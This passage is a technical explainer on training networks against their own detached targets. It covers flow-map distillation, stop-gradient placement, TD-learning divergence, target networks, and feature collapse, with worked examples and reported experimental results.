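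$$F_\tau(t, u, x) = F_0\big(s,\, u,\, F^*(t, s, x)\big), \qquad s = u - e^{-\tau}(u - t).$$

The learned jump follows the true path from $t$ to a hand-off time $s$, and the untrained map covers the rest. As training continues, $s$ moves towards $u$ and the part covered by the untrained map shrinks to zero. In LSD, the untrained map covers the jump from $t$ to $s$ and the true map covers the rest, with $s$ moving back towards $t$ during training.

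Suppose the true velocity is 1 everywhere and the untrained map leaves every point where it is. A jump from position 0 over the whole interval should land at 1. At $\tau = 1$ it lands at about 0.63, and at $\tau = 3$ at about 0.95. In general, under mild further conditions, the error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\tau}$.

Shen and colleagues checked the formulas by simulating the update equations on a grid in one to five spatial dimensions, using a velocity simple enough that the true map is known exactly. The simulations and formulas agreed almost perfectly across 220 million points. This confirms the algebra, but the simulations used no neural network. Nath, Stanic and colleagues independently derived the same kind of closed form for MeanFlow and a Lagrangian loss in *On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training* (2026), though they also found that training with finite step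 sizes can diverge.

The convergence proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the network can change its output at one input without changing its output at any other, which amounts to infinite capacity, and that training is continuous and uses exact averages instead of random batches. For improved MeanFlow, ESD and LSD, it also assumes that earlier training has made the network's velocity perfect. MeanFlow doesn't need that assumption, because its velocity comes from the data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that finite networks trained on random batches may behave differently.

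### Comparing stop-gradient placements

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, test how well the theory applies to real networks. They trained ESD and LSD in three versions: with no stop-gradient, with the placement from *How to build a consistency model*, and with their own "slim" placement, which leaves only $f(t,u,x)$ outside the stop-gradient so that the loss fits their theorem. The scores are Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Each score is an average over three training runs.

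| Objective | Stop-gradient | FID, 1 step | FID, 10 steps | FID, 100 steps | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | none | 34.3 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| ESD | original | 122.0 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
| ESD | slim | 25.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| LSD | none | 291.9 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| LSD | original | 25.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| LSD | slim | 47.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 26.9 |

The best version of each objective uses a stop-gradient, but putting one in the wrong place can hurt performance. ESD with the original placement did worse than ESD without a stop-gradient, and its one-step scores varied widely between runs. The slim placement used roughly half as much memory as no stop-gradient, because the software no longer had to differentiate through derivatives.

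A theorem about where training ends up is a poor guide to image quality. LSD without a stop-gradient produced by far the worst one-step images in the comparison, even though the true flow map is provably its only minimum. There is no such theorem for LSD with the stop-gradient in its original position, but its one-step images were among the best.

Shorter runs on the larger ImageNet collection gave similar results. Slim ESD reached a one-step FID of 128.7, against 287.6 without a stop-gradient. The original and slim versions of LSD were close, at 152.8 and 159.5, while LSD with no stop-gradient scored 390.8. All of these scores are poor, so they are better evidence about early progress than about where training ends.

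### Networks that cannot represent their targets

A real network can represent only some functions, and $T[f]$ may not be among them. Training then moves towards the projection $\Pi T[f]$, the closest function to $T[f]$ that the network can represent. The end point, called a projected fixed point, satisfies $f = \Pi T[f]$ instead of $f = T[f]$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that, for linear value functions, a unique projected fixed point equals the true value function only if the model can represent that function.

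Take a process that goes from A to B and then ends with an outcome of 1, so both true values are 1. Suppose the model has a single parameter and must set $V(A) = \theta$ and $V(B) = 2\theta$. A's target is $2\theta$ and B's target is 1. The combined update is

$$(2\theta - \theta) + 2(1 - 2\theta) = 2 - 3\theta,$$

which vanishes at $\theta = 2/3$. The closest this model can get to the true values is $\theta = 0.6$. Bootstrapping therefore adds an error of its own on top of the one that limited capacity makes unavoidable.

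A target network doesn't remove the extra error. Suppose a frozen copy of the model supplies A's target and updates only after the model has fit its targets as well as it can. Starting from 0, $\theta$ goes to 0.4, 0.56, 0.624 and 0.65, and approaches 2/3 again. Kang makes the general point that target networks steady the path of training but "do not change their destination".

Where training ends does depend on how often it visits each state. If training samples A twice as often as B in this example, $\theta$ ends at 1 instead of 2/3. A model with a separate number for each state would reach the correct values either way. In a refinement network, early outputs determine which states the later steps train on, so when capacity is limited they can affect where training ends, although no update rewards them for this.

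*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026) analyses very wide two-layer networks, trained with random noise in the updates and a penalty on large parameters. This setting is closer to real networks than that of the flow-map proofs. With a fixed target, the noise and penalty would make the network settle at a predictable speed. If this effect outweighs the movement of the target, training converges exponentially fast to a unique fixed point. The noise and penalty also bias the result, so the learned values are only approximately right. The same analysis covers a version of Q-learning.

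### What the fixed points imply about landscape shaping

Shen and colleagues do not discuss landscape shaping, so applying their results to it is an inference. The inference assumes that whatever training reliably produces should be visible in the equation that its end point satisfies.

The equation for flow maps contains only the velocity, which comes from the data, and the one for TD prediction contains only the rewards and the transitions between states. Information travels backwards, as in the A-B-C example, but it describes something the network didn't determine. Even halfway through training, the learned flow map consists of an untrained piece and a correct piece, and neither is shaped by what would be convenient later. This is good evidence against landscape shaping, within the limits of the proof.

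It applies less directly to refinement networks, whose early outputs become inputs to later steps. In the previous section's example, matching led $z_1$ to the fixed point 5 when the right answer was 3. That fixed point is unique, but it depends on both the data and how the later steps respond to $z_1$. MeanFlow avoids the problem because its training inputs are mixtures of noise and real images, never the network's own earlier outputs.

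A system that acts on its scores will head for the best outcome it has found, as in the earlier example of state C's second exit. Q-learning is different because the maximum in its target builds this steering into the fixed point. There is only one fixed point, so successful training reaches it from any starting point, with the stop-gradient in place throughout. This is landscape shaping if the "actions" are a refinement network's choices of intermediate state.

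Some objectives, such as the self-distillation term without data, have many fixed points, including useless ones. Methods for learning image features have similar trivial solutions. For these objectives, we can't tell from the equation alone what training will produce.

Treutlein and Hudson give a partial answer for the case where announcing a probability $p$ changes the true probability to $f(p)$. They prove that, under mild conditions on the scoring rule, small detached updates converge to a nearby fixed point if the slope of $f$ there is less than 1. If the slope is greater than 1, the updates push the announcement away from the fixed point. Suppose that in the bank-run example a forecast of 50% would also prove accurate, but that around 50% each extra point in the forecast adds more than a point to the real risk. Training will move the forecast away from 50% to 5% or 95%, even though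 50% is just as truthful.

A forecast's effect on the world therefore helps determine which forecast training settles on. It does this by changing which forecasts are stable, not by making training reward particular outcomes, so this is not landscape shaping in the narrow sense. In a refinement network with several fixed points, the way later steps respond to early ones can influence what the early steps finally learn, even when every update only trains the early steps to match the later ones.

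## Mathematical results: when training on one's own targets diverges

An unstable fixed point does little harm if training can settle on another one, as in the bank-run example. If the unstable point is the only one, the network's outputs can grow without limit, even when that point is the correct answer and the network can represent it.

### One weight, two predictions

The model from the previous section has a single parameter, $w$, and predicts $V(A) = w$ at state A and $V(B) = 2w$ at state B. State A leads to B, and the discount factor is 0.99. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0, and $w = 0$ predicts both correctly. In lecture slides by Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, $w$ starts at 10 and the step size is 0.1. Suppose training updates only the prediction at A.

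That prediction is 10 and its target is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. The update closes a tenth of the difference and raises $w$ to 10.98. But the prediction at B depends on the same weight, so it rises from 20 to 21.96, and A's next target is 21.74. The prediction has gone up by 0.98 and the target by 1.94, which leaves a wider gap than before. In general,

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + 0.1\,(0.99 \cdot 2w - w) = 1.098\,w.$$

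Fifty updates multiply $w$ by about 107. A smaller step size slows the growth without stopping it.

The target moves because A and B share a weight. If they had separate weights, A would rise to 19.8 and stop. That would also be wrong, but later updates at B could correct it.

Without the stop-gradient, training follows the full gradient of the loss $\tfrac12(w - 1.98w)^2 = \tfrac12(0.98w)^2$, and each update multiplies $w$ by about 0.904. After 50 updates, $w$ has fallen from 10 to 0.06. Baird (1995) called this kind of training "residual gradient" and showed that it can be very slow. Baird therefore proposed a mixture of the two updates, designed to keep the full gradient's guarantee of convergence and recover some of the speed.

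So a network can move its own detached targets, and with them its own outputs, a very long way, but this doesn't show that it steers them towards anything. If $w$ starts at −10 instead of 10, it grows just as fast in the negative direction. The loss also grows more than 11,000-fold over the 50 updates, so moving the target doesn't improve the network by the measure it is trained on. The full gradient, which does account for the target's movement, lowers $w$. The growth happens because the update ignores the weight's influence on the target, whereas landscape shaping would require training to use that influence.

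The example does count against the simpler argument that a detached target is as safe as an external one because no gradient reaches it. In a refinement network, training step 1's output to match step 2's will usually change step 2's output too, and whether the gap closes depends on which output moves further.

### Which states get the updates

This example trains only at A, and updates at B would counteract the growth in $w$. Suppose the process ends after B with an outcome of 0. An update at B changes $w$ by $0.1 \times 2 \times (0 - 2w) = -0.4w$, while an update at A changes it by $+0.098w$. On average, $w$ grows only if A gets more than about four times as many updates as B.

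However, updating every state equally often does not always prevent divergence. Baird's counterexample, also from 1995, has seven states, and every reward is again 0. The learner estimates the values for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always moves to state 7 and stays there. Its data come from a different policy, which visits all seven states equally often. The learner has eight weights and predicts $2w_i + w_8$ for each state $i$ from 1 to 6, and $w_7 + 2w_8$ for state 7. In the usual set-up, $w_7$ starts at 10 and every other weight starts at 1.

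The predictions are then 3 at the first six states and 12 at state 7, and the target is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 everywhere. Suppose we compute one update for each state from these predictions, with a step size of 0.01, and apply their sum. The updates for the first six states raise $w_8$, and the update for state 7 lowers it only slightly, because that prediction is just 0.12 above its target. The first six predictions rise to 3.89. State 7's prediction includes $w_8$ multiplied by 2, so it rises more, to 13.06, which raises the target to 12.93. The gap between the first six predictions and their target therefore grows from 8.88 to 9.04. With more updates the weights grow without limit, although setting all of them to 0 would give the right answer.

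Later algorithms called gradient TD methods do converge on this example, though *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) describes them as slow there. They train a second set of parameters alongside the first, and practitioners rarely use them because it is hard to tune how fast the two sets learn relative to each other.

TD learning converges with probability one if the data come from the policy that the learner is evaluating and the model is linear, meaning that its prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved this in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* for updates along a single endless run of the process, and they bounded the error of the result.

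A short calculation shows why the source of the data matters. Let $e(s)$ be the difference between the current prediction at state $s$ and the prediction at the fixed point. With very small steps, half the squared distance between the weights and their fixed-point values changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(s)\,(\gamma\, e(s') - e(s))\big] \;\le\; \|e\|_{\text{now}}\big(\gamma\,\|e\|_{\text{next}} - \|e\|_{\text{now}}\big).$$

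Here $\|e\|_{\text{now}}$ is the root-mean-square size of $e$ over the states that receive updates, and $\|e\|_{\text{next}}$ is its size over the states that follow them. The weights therefore approach the fixed point as long as $\gamma\|e\|_{\text{next}}$ is smaller than $\|e\|_{\text{now}}$. If the updated states come from a long run of the process, the states that follow them are the same states in the same proportions, so the two sizes are equal and the condition holds because $\gamma$ is less than 1. In the $w$ and $2w$ example, training updates only A, where the error is $w$, and the next state is always B, where the error is $2w$. The condition fails because $\gamma\|e\|_{\text{next}}$ is $1.98|w|$, which is larger than $\|e\|_{\text{now}} = |w|$.

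Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, use the same condition to explain the "deadly triad". Sutton and Barto (2018) use this term in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, for the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation (a model in which changing one prediction changes others) and off-policy data, which come from a different policy than the one being evaluated. In the $w$ and $2w$ example, removing any of the three prevents the divergence. Without bootstrapping, A's target is the actual outcome of 0, and each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9. Without function approximation, A and B have separate numbers, and neither diverges. With on-policy data, the updates follow the process to its end, and those at B outweigh those at A.

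The guarantee for on-policy data covers only linear models. Fellows and colleagues show that a neural network's update has an additional term, the gap between prediction and target multiplied by the curvature of the network's output as a function of its parameters. This term has no bound in general, and some nonlinear models are known to diverge even with on-policy data.

A refinement network that learns from its own later outputs uses bootstrapping and function approximation by design. Training it on states in different proportions than its refinement steps produce them is the counterpart of training on off-policy data. This would happen, for example, if the early steps got many updates towards the network's own later outputs, while the last step, which has the external target, got few.

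### What a target network changes

Deep Q-networks, which learned to play Atari games, combine all three parts of the triad and have still been very successful. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) count the target network among deep Q-networks' major improvements over linear Q-learning. This delayed copy of the network seems like a natural help, because it stops the target from moving at every update.

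In the $w$ and $2w$ example, a delayed copy only slows the divergence. Let $\bar w$ be the copy's weight. The update becomes

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w + 0.1\,(1.98\,\bar w - w) = 0.9\,w + 0.198\,\bar w.$$

If the copy is reset to the current weight after every $K$ updates, each round of $K$ updates multiplies $w$ by $1.98 - 0.98 \times 0.9^K$. With $K = 10$ this factor is about 1.64, so 50 updates increase $w$ about 12-fold instead of 107-fold. If the network fits the frozen target completely before each reset, $w$ nearly doubles each round.

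A general condition that covers this case comes from van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*. Suppose that, with the copy frozen, an update shrinks the distance between any two settings of the weights to at most $q$ times what it was, with $q$ below 1. The difference $1 - q$ is the contraction slack. Suppose also that moving the copy by one unit moves the result of an update by at most $L$, the sensitivity to the frozen target. Then a refresh after $K$ updates changes distances by a factor of at most

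$$q^K + L\,\frac{1 - q^K}{1 - q},$$

which is below 1 exactly when $L < 1 - q$. The condition doesn't depend on $K$. In the example, the slack is 0.1 and the sensitivity is 0.198, so it fails. If the prediction at B were $w/2$ instead of $2w$, the sensitivity would be 0.0495, and $w$ would shrink to 0.

With random samples, the slack must also cover the noise, and van der Werf and colleagues prove that the weights then converge to a region around the fixed point. Their bound on the region's size doesn't depend on $K$. They simulated a two-state problem 20,000 times with refreshes after 1, 2, 3 and 5 updates. Longer intervals gave faster progress per refresh but slightly slower progress per sample. For neural networks, they assume the two properties of the update without proving them.

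Their condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, as Baird's counterexample shows. In that example, training diverges when the copy refreshes after every update, so the condition fails, and it therefore fails for every $K$. Yet Fellows and colleagues found that training converges if the interval is long enough. With a step size of 0.01, training diverged when the copy refreshed every 1, 5 or 10 updates, more slowly at 5 and 10, and converged at intervals of 500 or more.

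Fitting the frozen target completely helps in Baird's example but not in the $w$ and $2w$ example. Baird's model has eight weights for seven states, and the data cover all seven, so the model can match every frozen target exactly. Each complete fit sets all seven predictions to 0.99 times the frozen copy's prediction for state 7, so the predictions shrink by 1% per refresh. In the $w$ and $2w$ example, no update covers B, so a better fit at A only moves B's prediction further from its correct value.

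*Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind for linear models with more weights than they need to fit the data. With a target network, such a model converges under a weaker condition than usual. Neither the target network nor the extra weights give this guarantee alone. The condition holds for average updates over all states and actions, and for batches of complete runs. When runs break off early, the method has to be modified to treat their final states differently. The data in the $w$ and $2w$ example break off this way, since they reach B but never update it.

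Fellows and colleagues also cover nonlinear models. They require that fitting the frozen target completely would bring the network closer to the fixed point, that the step size is small enough for the fitting itself to be stable, and that there are enough updates between refreshes. The step size must also stay above some minimum. If it decays towards zero, as classical convergence proofs require, the target network makes no difference to stability in their analysis. In the example, $w$ hardly moves between refreshes when the steps are tiny, so the copy is nearly the same as the network.

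When complete fits don't bring the network closer to a fixed point, they propose adding a term to the update that vanishes whenever the network and its copy agree, so the fixed points don't change. They conclude that tuning the step size and the refresh interval is then enough, whatever the data. That is too strong, because their theorem also requires the fitting to be stable, and in the $w$ and $2w$ example stable fitting rules out convergence. Right after a refresh the copies agree, so the extra term is zero and $w$ starts to move away from 0 as before. If the fitting is stable, $w$ then settles further from 0 than the copy, however strong the term is. Kang more cautiously warns that a target network does not keep linear models from diverging on off-policy data when complete fits fail to contract.

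Zhang and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by changing the solution that the network is trained towards. They update the copy much more slowly than the network, cap the size of the weights in the copy's update, and add a ridge penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero. In the $w$ and $2w$ example, a penalty of strength $\eta$ changes the complete fit from $1.98\,\bar w$ to $1.98\,\bar w/(1+\eta)$, so $w$ shrinks once $\eta$ exceeds 0.98. They prove convergence for linear models in general, provided the size of the features stays within a limit that depends on $\eta$. The result also covers Q-learning while the policy that collects the data keeps changing.

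With the penalty, training converges to a fixed point of the penalised problem, where the predictions are biased but sometimes more accurate than at the unpenalised fixed point. In a two-state problem from earlier work, the unpenalised fixed point becomes arbitrarily inaccurate as one state's share of the samples approaches about 71%. A penalty of 0.01 didn't prevent this, but penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 kept the error small.

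Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on Baird's counterexample, for plain prediction and for two versions of Q-learning. Training diverged without a target network, even with a mild penalty, but converged with one, even with the penalty set to zero. Their theorem does not cover the zero-penalty case, and they leave open when the penalty can be dropped. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) has since proved that target networks can make linear Q-learning converge to the exact projected fixed point, under explicit conditions on the step size and on how fast the possible updates can grow. Lee's result covers both periodic copying and gradual averaging.

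These results concern whether the predictions stay finite and where they settle, and none of them rules out steering. For example, a target network that stabilises Q-learning only makes it reach the same steering fixed point more reliably.

### Flow maps and the size of the steps

In the $w$ and $2w$ example, training diverges at every step size because of a shared weight. Nath and colleagues found a different cause of divergence in flow maps. Their analysis, like the convergence proof in the previous section, involves no shared weights. They show that with infinitely small steps, training converges to the true flow map, and sampling the times unevenly changes only how fast it converges. But with steps of any fixed size, training can diverge even from an arbitrarily small starting error.

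The cause is the derivative in MeanFlow's target, because a small error that varies steeply has a large rate of change. Suppose the learned average velocity is wrong by $\varepsilon(u-t)^m$, where $t$ and $u$ are the start and end times of the jump. Nath and colleagues show that, with uniform sampling, an update with step size $\eta$ multiplies this error by

$$1 - \eta(m+1).$$

With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies an error with $m = 2$ by 0.7 and an error with $m = 24$ by −1.5. The first shrinks, but the second, if it starts at 0.001, exceeds 1 after 18 updates. With infinitely small steps, the error with $m = 24$ would disappear faster than the one with $m = 2$. For any fixed step size, some component of the error varies too steeply to shrink, and mathematicians call such a problem stiff. Nath and colleagues trained a lookup table with errors of this form, using $m = 2$, 8 and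 24, and confirmed that steeper errors needed smaller step sizes to stop them growing.

The minus sign in −1.5 means the error changes direction at every update. Each update overshoots the correct value by more than the last, so the network moves its own targets, but not towards any particular output.

The Lagrangian loss, which is based on a jump's end time instead of its start, can diverge in the same way. Even with infinitely small steps, Nath and colleagues' bound on its error grows exponentially with how sharply the velocity varies from place to place, while their bound for MeanFlow doesn't. They trained small neural networks in 64 dimensions on the velocity $\lambda x$, which pushes points apart faster as $\lambda$ rises. MeanFlow had the lower error for every $\lambda$ they tried between 0.25 and 4, and the networks trained with the Lagrangian loss failed to learn the map once $\lambda$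 was above 3.5.

The standard remedy is adaptive normalisation, which reduces the update when the gap between prediction and target is large. If $r$ is that gap, the normalised update is proportional to

$$\frac{r}{(\|r\|^2 + c)^p},$$

where $c$ is a small constant and $p$ sets the strength. When the gap is large, the size of the update is roughly proportional to $\|r\|^{1-2p}$. With no normalisation ($p = 0$) it grows in proportion to the gap, at $p = 0.5$ it levels off, and at $p = 1$ it shrinks as the gap grows. Nath and colleagues prove that every update stays below a fixed size if $p$ is at least 0.5.

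Limiting each update doesn't stop many updates from adding up. In the $w$ and $2w$ example, normalisation would move $w$ from 10 to about 15 in 50 updates with $p = 0.5$, and to about 10.5 with $p = 1$, but $w$ would keep growing in both cases. MeanFlow does better because its average update points towards the true flow map. For $p = 1$, Nath and colleagues prove that training ends up within a small distance of the true map, and that smaller steps reduce this distance. The proof assumes that the squared gap grows at most linearly with the number of updates.

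They also tested normalisation on images, using CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, a set of face photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. A trained model with fixed parameters supplied the velocity, so only the rest of the target came from the network being trained. The scores are FIDs (lower is better) after 200,000 updates with the MeanFlow loss, averaged over three runs.

| Strength $p$ | CIFAR-10, 1 step | CIFAR-10, 4 steps | FFHQ, 1 step | FFHQ, 4 steps |
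|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.62 | 9.60 | 15.38 | 12.49 |
| 0.25 | 6.81 | 6.49 | 10.92 | 9.72 |
| 0.5 | 5.51 | 4.93 | 8.93 | 8.15 |
| 0.75 | 5.46 | 4.78 | 8.67 | 7.69 |
| 1 | 5.61 | 4.69 | 10.11 | 7.85 |
| 1.25 | 5.93 | 4.46 | 12.70 | 9.89 |
| 1.5 | 6.32 | 5.48 | 20.25 | 13.92 |

Normalisation strengths between 0.5 and 1 worked well on both datasets. Much stronger normalisation hurt performance on FFHQ, where the two-step score at $p = 1.5$ averaged 57 and varied enormously between runs. With the Lagrangian loss on CIFAR-10, the one-step score improved from 74.0 without normalisation to 39.6 at $p = 1$.

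Training without normalisation gave worse images, but it didn't diverge. The scores also don't change abruptly at $p = 0.5$, where updates become bounded in theory. At least about two thirds of the best one-step improvement was already present at $p = 0.25$, where updates can still be arbitrarily large. The experiments also normalised each training example by its own gap, while the theorem uses the average gap over all inputs. Normalisation may therefore have helped simply by keeping a few examples with very large errors from dominating the training.

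## Training experiments: value networks and one-step image generators

The examples of divergence so far are tiny and were designed to fail. Deep Q-networks contain the same ingredients and still learned to play Atari games. To find out how often such networks diverge in practice, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained 336 variants of a deep Q-network three times on each of 57 Atari games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, 2018).

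### How often deep Q-learning diverged

They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They called predictions beyond that bound, which had to be wrong, *soft divergence*. No run diverged without limit, but 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning showed soft divergence. Predictions often climbed past a million and then came back below 100.

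Training on the $w$ and $2w$ example can recover in the same way if the model has one more parameter. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a version in which state B leads back to itself and both states get equally many updates. With $w$ alone, training diverges. When they added a learnable number $u$, making the predictions $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$, the predictions rose sharply before falling to the correct value of 0. We calculate that, with small updates and a discount factor of 0.99, training pushes $u$ up towards 48, where the predictions are $49w$ and $50w$. Because these are almost equal, A's target is only slightly larger than A's prediction, and $w$ starts to shrink once $u$ passes about 47.5.

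The choice of target strongly affected how often training soft-diverged. Q-learning tends to overestimate, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the best action with one network and taking its score from another. About 10% of runs soft-diverged when a delayed copy of the network supplied the score, compared with 33% when the delayed copy only chose the action and the current network supplied the score. Correcting the overestimation therefore made soft divergence less common, and delaying the target reduced it further.

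Three other settings changed the rate for plain Q-learning:

| Setting | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real rewards in the target before the network's prediction takes over | 10 steps: 21% | 1 step: 94% |
| Choice of past experience to train on | uniform: 52% | strongly favouring large errors: 77% |
| Network size | small: 53% | larger: 67% |

Longer stretches of real reward make the target less self-generated, and favouring large errors moves the training data further from what the policy would produce, so both effects agree with the theory. The effect of network size surprised van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected a larger network to behave more like a lookup table, which cannot diverge this way.

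Runs with soft divergence usually played worse, but some networks with predictions around 1,000 played reasonably well, probably because inflated scores can still rank the actions correctly. Larger networks played better despite diverging more often, and the best configuration used plain Q-learning with a large network, 10-step targets and uniform sampling. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer note in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that delayed copies are still common.

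In a lookup table, a single update moves a prediction by the step size times its gap from the target. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that this rule fails even for linear models, where the movement also scales with the squared length of the state's feature vector. In the $w$ and $2w$ example, the feature at B is 2, so an update there moves B's prediction four times as far as the rule implies. Neural networks have no such simple correction.

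Rojas and Lee trained two networks on the Atari game Breakout and compared the gap with the subsequent movement divided by the step size. These differed more in the network with 6.7 million parameters than in the one with 0.4 million, and the difference shrank as training settled. Both networks had the same number of layers, so the experiment mainly compares sizes, although Rojas and Lee attribute the result to greater nonlinearity.

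The mismatch can itself cause instability. Some algorithms also use the gap to estimate the average reward, then use that estimate to compute the next target. In the Breakout experiments, this estimate could diverge when it was based on the gap, but it was much more stable when based on the actual movement. The experiments measured only the size of predictions and the quality of play, so they don't show whether early predictions change for the benefit of later ones.

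### What bootstrapping does to a network's features

A network with sensible predictions may still have changed internally. The last layer of a value network typically takes a few hundred numbers, called features, and computes each value as a weighted sum of them. If two states have the same features, the network cannot give them different values.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many independent features such networks really use. They put the features of many states into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$, which show how much the features vary in each independent direction. The *effective rank* is the smallest $k$ for which

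$$\frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d} \ge 0.99.$$

After an initial period of learning, the effective rank fell in every set of tasks tested. On Atari games with a fixed dataset, networks with 512 features eventually used only 20 to 100 directions. Four times as much data didn't prevent this, and more updates on the same data made it worse. Performance generally declined along with the rank.

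Several controls suggest that self-generated targets cause the fall in rank. The rank still fell when Kumar and colleagues restarted the network from scratch for every new set of targets, so a bad starting point left over from earlier training cannot explain it. It also fell when the policy stayed fixed. But the rank did not collapse when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns, the total rewards that actually followed each state. On small grid mazes, where they could compute the correct values exactly, training on those values also kept the rank high.

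Their explanation is that a short round of gradient descent fits the broad patterns in a target better than the fine ones. An external target still contains the missed detail in the next round, but a self-generated target lacks whatever the network failed to fit. Suppose each round preserves 98% of a broad pattern and 50% of a fine one, and the rewards add one new unit of each per round. The broad pattern builds up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 units and the fine one to only 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so the broad pattern comes to dominate. Kumar and colleagues prove a result of this kind for simplified models of a network.

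This fall in rank is a side effect of self-generated targets on the network's internal structure, but it differs from landscape shaping. As the rank fell, the networks became worse at fitting their later targets, whereas training that prepared them for later steps should have made them better at it.

Two networks with the same rank can use different features. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which features three training methods produce: Monte Carlo targets, TD targets behind a stop-gradient, and TD targets with the full gradient. In each case the model learns its features while predicting several quantities at once, such as how often the process will visit each state.

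Suppose a process moves from A to B and then stays at B. With a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted number of visits, counting the present one, is 1 to A and 1 to B if the process starts at A. If it starts at B, the numbers are 0 and 2. Now give the model a single feature per state, and let it predict both numbers as fixed multiples of that feature. It cannot get all four numbers right, so it has to compromise. If training weights both states equally, the results of Le Lan and colleagues give these answers:

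- With Monte Carlo targets, B's feature ends up 1.62 times as large as A's, because this gives the smallest squared error.
- With detached TD targets, A and B end up with equal features.
- With the full gradient, every choice of feature can reach the same minimum loss, so the loss favours none of them.

TD learning settles on equal features for A and B because the next state is always B. When the features are equal, the next state's feature is the same as the current one, so the model can express its next prediction with the feature it already has. In general, detached TD learning tends to learn features whose average over the next states is a combination of the current state's features, while Monte Carlo training has no such tendency.

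Such a set doesn't always exist. When three states follow each other in a circle and the model has two features, the features that TD learns rotate forever, an example of the endless circling that can occur when updates don't descend a loss. The rotation doesn't harm value learning, because every pair of features along the way is equally good on average over possible rewards.

Le Lan and colleagues tested the theory on 30 randomly generated processes with 50 states each. The three methods learned different features, as predicted, and the difference between TD and Monte Carlo disappeared when the transitions were symmetric, meaning that for any two states, the process was as likely to move from the first to the second as from the second to the first. These tests gave each state its own adjustable features, and the theory assumes the output weights adapt fully at every moment. A neural network,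 where changing one state's features changes those of others, may behave differently.

Even so, this is evidence that a detached target can affect what a network represents, and it is more direct than the loss of rank. The data and the model stay the same, so only the form of the target determines whether A and B look alike. But the process moves to B whatever the learner predicts, so the features adapt to transitions that the learner doesn't control. In a refinement network, the next state is the network's own next iterate. If the result carried over, early features would learn to reflect what later steps do with them. The early steps would then predict the later ones better, but there would be no pressure to change where the later steps lead.

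### Letting the gradient through the target

By contrast, Vincent and colleagues gave each learner credit for its effect on the next. They trained a chain of value functions, $Q_1$ to $Q_5$, starting from a fixed $Q_0$. The target for each function is the reward plus the highest discounted value that the previous function gives in the next state. The ordinary version of this chain detaches every target, but theirs also differentiates the targets, so $Q_1$ learns both to match its own target and to make the target for $Q_2$ easier to match. This is landscape shaping in the narrow sense, with value functions in place of refinement steps.

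A chain of single numbers shows the effect. Each number's target is half the previous number, and its loss is half its squared error. $V_0$ is fixed at 1, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ also start at 1. The derivative of $V_1$'s loss is $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$. Differentiating $V_2$'s loss with respect to $V_1$ adds $-0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$, because a higher $V_1$ brings $V_2$'s target closer to $V_2$. The total is +0.25, so $V_1$ starts moving towards its target half as fast as it would with a stop-gradient. If each target is *minus* half the previous number, the extra term is +0.75 and speeds $V_1$ up instead.

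Vincent and colleagues found both outcomes in a three-state problem where the model can represent only predictions that lie on a spiral around the correct answer. When the spiral wound one way, detached training moved the predictions away from the answer, while training with the full gradient moved them towards it. When the spiral wound the other way, both methods approached the answer, but the extra gradient held back the early functions and detached training was faster.

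The extra gradient improved performance in larger tests. On 10 Atari games, the new method performed 20% better than a standard deep Q-network, averaged over all of training. An older method that also differentiates its target reached only about 70% of the standard network's performance. The new method also beat the detached version of its own chain. When the new and standard methods both used a stronger network and training recipe, the gain on these games shrank to 5%. In simulated robot control the gain was 7%, and on Atari with a fixed dataset the new method did twice as well as its baseline.

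The comparison with the detached chain nearly isolates the effect of the stop-gradient. The only other difference is that the full-gradient version needs auxiliary networks to predict the average gap between target and prediction. Without them, random variation in the samples would bias the gradient, as it did when the predictions for B and C moved towards A's in the earlier example. The advantage was largest when the networks made many updates for each new piece of data, and almost disappeared when they made few. Either better preparation of later functions or steadier optimisation could produce this pattern, and game scores aren't enough to distinguish between them.

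*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) also reports steadier training. Its method differentiates the target directly and uses no delayed copy of the network. On five simulated control tasks, the method's performance rose steadily, while a deep Q-network's fluctuated strongly. The direct gradient is unbiased only if the environment is deterministic or a simulator can supply two independent samples of the next state.

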